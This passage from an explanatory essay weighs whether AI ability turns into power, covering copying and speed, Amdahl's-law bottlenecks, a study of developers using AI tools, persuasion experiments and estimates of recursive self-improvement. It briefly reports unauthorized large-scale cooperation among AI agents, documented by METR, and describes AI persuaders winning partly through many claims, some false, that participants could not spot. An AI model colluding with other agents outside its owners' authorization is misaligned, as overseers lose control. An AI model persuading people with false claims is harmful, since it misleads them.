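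Ordinary experience with AI will be hard to interpret. If a system gains no power, that may be because its owners restrict it, not because intelligence brings little. If a company makes billions with an AI, the customers, lawyers and money the company supplied may explain part of the success. Researchers could run a fairer test by giving systems of different ability the same money, information and permissions, and having them trade or negotiate with people in a controlled setting. They could then see whether results kept improving as the systems became more able than the best human participants.

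## What copying, speed and coordination change for AI systems

The children in SMPY's top 1 in 10,000 grew up to face limits besides ability. Each had one body and perhaps 40 years of working life, needed years to pass on what they knew, and relied on employers or funders for money and permission. Many also wanted free time more than influence. Some of these limits come from being human, so they might not apply to software of the same ability.

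### Which human limits apply to software

A company that has trained an AI model can run as many copies as its computers allow, while even a brilliant surgeon can work in only one operating theatre at a time. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would consist of millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, and each copy would work at 10 to 100 times human speed.

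The most able people hold few powerful positions largely because they are so rare, but AI systems can be copied. The United States has about 26,000 adults in the top 1 in 10,000 for ability. A million copies of an AI system with the same ability would outnumber them by nearly 40 to one.

Speed would similarly shorten the time needed to do a career's worth of work. A 40-year career at 2,000 hours a year is 80,000 hours of work. A system running day and night at ten times human speed would do that much work in 11 months, and one running at 100 times human speed would need about five weeks.

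However, running more copies or running them faster takes computing power, which costs money. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices customers pay. That would come to $600,000 over 250 working days, though OpenAI's own costs are probably lower.

Slow communication is harder to assess. Dwarkesh Patel, who doubts that intelligence alone brings much power, thinks AI systems would have large advantages as organizations. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, he imagines a central AI that sends out copies of itself and then absorbs what each has learned, so that one manager could in effect attend every meeting in a company. He argues for this picture without measurements and gives only a 25% chance that it roughly describes how such firms will work.

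Part of this is already true, since every copy of a model starts with the same training. But for now, copies mostly have to share what they learn on the job through written notes or wait for the next round of training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) mentions models that keep updating themselves while in use as something AI research might yet discover.

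Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If ten independent reviewers each miss a certain kind of error one time in five, all ten will miss it about once in 10 million cases. Ten identical copies with the same information could all miss it one time in five. Similarity also limits the benefit of numbers in Joseph Henrich's model of culture, in which larger groups improve faster. Making the group a thousand times larger adds 6.9β to each generation's gain, where β measures how much individuals vary, so near-identical copies would add much less than the same number of different people.

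Human teams depend heavily on how well their members cooperate, and Patel expects copies of one AI system to cooperate almost perfectly. But this would not guarantee that the copies do what their owner wants. Patel also expects a worse conflict between the AI workers, who would know everything about the firm, and its shareholders, who would know almost nothing. In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, documented unauthorized large-scale cooperation among AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves).

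Dependence on sponsors may limit AI systems more than it limits people. The mathematicians whom the Nazis dismissed could take their knowledge to another country, but a model normally runs only while somebody pays for the computers and leaves them on. The sponsor may also give the model far more money, data and customers than a young scientist could hope for. The model's work could then have an enormous impact while its owner kept the power.

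Lack of interest in influence hardly limits AI systems. Some of SMPY's participants did not want to work long hours, but software can work on a political campaign for as long as someone runs it, and it needs only an instruction rather than ambition. Yudkowsky's fear that a system would seek power without being told to is a separate matter.

### Bottlenecks

Economists use "marginal returns to labour" to mean how much more a business produces if it adds one worker and changes nothing else. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from another pilot. Amodei proposes thinking about "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

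He lists five things that can limit those returns. Cells and machines work at their own speed. Data may be missing, as in Kelly's example of particle physics. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws, such as the rules for clinical trials, slow things down, and so do habits. Finally, nothing can break the laws of physics.

Suppose a project takes 100 days. For 80 of them people read, plan and write, and for the other 20 they wait for cells to grow or for an official to sign a form. If software does the first part 100 times faster, the 80 days shrink to 0.8. The whole project then takes 20.8 days, so it runs about 4.8 times faster:

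1 / (0.2 + 0.8/100) ≈ 4.8

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The table shows how much faster the whole job gets under other assumptions.

| Share of the job that speeds up | That share runs 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once software does 80% of a job 100 times faster, making the software even faster barely shortens the whole job. Extending it to 95% of the job more than triples the overall speedup. The range of work a system can do may therefore matter more than its speed.

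A thousand copies could run a thousand projects at once, but each project would still take about three weeks because copies cannot shorten the 20 days of waiting. Running them at once helps if the projects don't depend on one another's results and somebody provides a thousand sets of equipment.

Greater ability might shorten the wait itself. If a more able system chose better experiments and needed only half as many, the 20 days would become 10 and the project would run more than nine times faster. Amodei expects other limits to restrict what intelligence can achieve at first, but he thinks AI systems will increasingly find ways around many of them, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace experiments on animals.

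Amodei is especially hopeful about biology. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and he thinks many more talented researchers could raise the rate of these discoveries at least tenfold. He points out that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill, but cumulative advantage would produce the same pattern. His better argument is that many discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Such delays are easier to spot afterwards, though, and Amodei has a financial interest in optimistic forecasts because he runs a company that sells AI.

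### More code, few more users

Software development is a good place to look for bottlenecks because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers one year earlier.

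Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes). But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions users install.

Under Amdahl's law, 180% more commits would lead to about 30% more releases if the work AI sped up had been a little over a third of the effort behind a release. Doing that work instantly would raise releases by less than 60% if nothing else changed.

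Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which each stage combines the work coming in from the stage before with human effort, such as checking it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Giving the two equal weight, for illustration, makes the output of a stage

(½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the incoming work, H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling the incoming work raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of it raises output by only 26%.

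The researchers also looked at four large app marketplaces. New apps had become more common in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased. Perhaps the extra apps were poor, or perhaps users need time to find good ones, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

The developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so just as they were getting busier. Demirer and colleagues checked for this in several ways and found no sign of it, but they could not assign tools at random. The study also doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use. It is good evidence that making one stage much faster has a modest effect on the final product, though 30% more releases is still a large gain compared with most technologies. It can't show what would happen if AI also took over reviewing and releasing, because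 people still did much of that work in this period.

Laboratory science may have a similar bottleneck. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that surveyed 637 American and British researchers. They reported saving about seven hours a week with AI, but nearly half said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) notes that AI is helping less in the laboratory. The survey results are researchers' own estimates, and Google, which took part in the study, sells AI. A backlog could also grow because AI makes it easy to produce hypotheses that aren't worth testing.

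### Whether machines can persuade

Software cannot have much influence over people if it is bad at persuading them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how persuasive AI is in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The table shows how much further their opinions moved than those of people who chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic.

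| Persuader | Average shift on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

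The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, who were some of the best in the world. Without those limits, it beat them by making about three times as many factual claims per conversation. Participants were bad at telling which claims were false, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones.

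In another experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

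This is strong evidence that machines can influence people, at least in writing. It is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interests, because giving a few pence to charity does the donor little harm. Winning an election or a boardroom vote also takes more than one successful 15-minute conversation with a stranger. Participants were paid to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI may not be more persuasive than someone the listener already knows and trusts.

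Copying could matter more here than the difference of a few points. The typical canvasser in one of the experiments had held about 10,000 such conversations in their career. Ten thousand copies of an AI could hold that many in 15 minutes, if 10,000 people agreed to talk to them. The main limit would then be getting people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues add that influence might go to whoever can afford the best systems, or to the companies that decide what those systems argue for.

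### Whether AI speeds up its own progress

AI research is the field in which loosening these limits could have the largest effect, because better AI could help build still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether this feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating even if companies added no more people or computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In a simplified model, it happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

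(return to research) × (effect of AI ability on research) × (effect of better algorithms on AI ability) > 1

The first number is estimated at 1, because algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while research effort also tripled. The third is estimated at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many AI tests. The second number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make research at least about 15% more productive.

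Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI companies are to self-sustaining feedback using a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave little clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have meant a gain of more than ninefold. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, although it seems to be getting stronger.

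The conclusion depends on uncertain numbers. The engineers estimated the fourfold gain themselves, and their figure is probably too high, which strengthens the conclusion. But the researchers also list a newer estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. Research effort has probably grown faster than that recently, which would raise the threshold again.

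Newer evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up AI development substantially. In November 2026 METR reported on an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. *KI macht sich selber besser*, on the South Tyrolean news site stol.it, puts that share at roughly 80%. It adds that AI could not yet contribute substantially to the most important stages of training entirely by itself.

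These findings are consistent with the earlier calculation. If AI help doubled the speed of research once, progress would be twice as fast from then on but wouldn't accelerate further. Acceleration sustains itself only if each improvement raises the speed again. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that the feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone notices progress speeding up. The feedback can also become self-amplifying across an industry that shares its improvements, even if no single company would reach that point alone.

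Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation is based on only one doubling, which is very little data, and readers can't check the most relevant evidence, because Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published report.

OpenAI estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed by themselves rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. The company says people were still central to the work in October. The agents' help was also uneven. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. These figures are OpenAI's assessment of its own products, and they measure completed tasks rather than improvements in models.

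Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not spread far beyond AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think the first gains would probably come in areas where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. Medicine and politics might change much more slowly. AI companies also need permission to build data centres, and in the first three months of 2026, local opposition stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.
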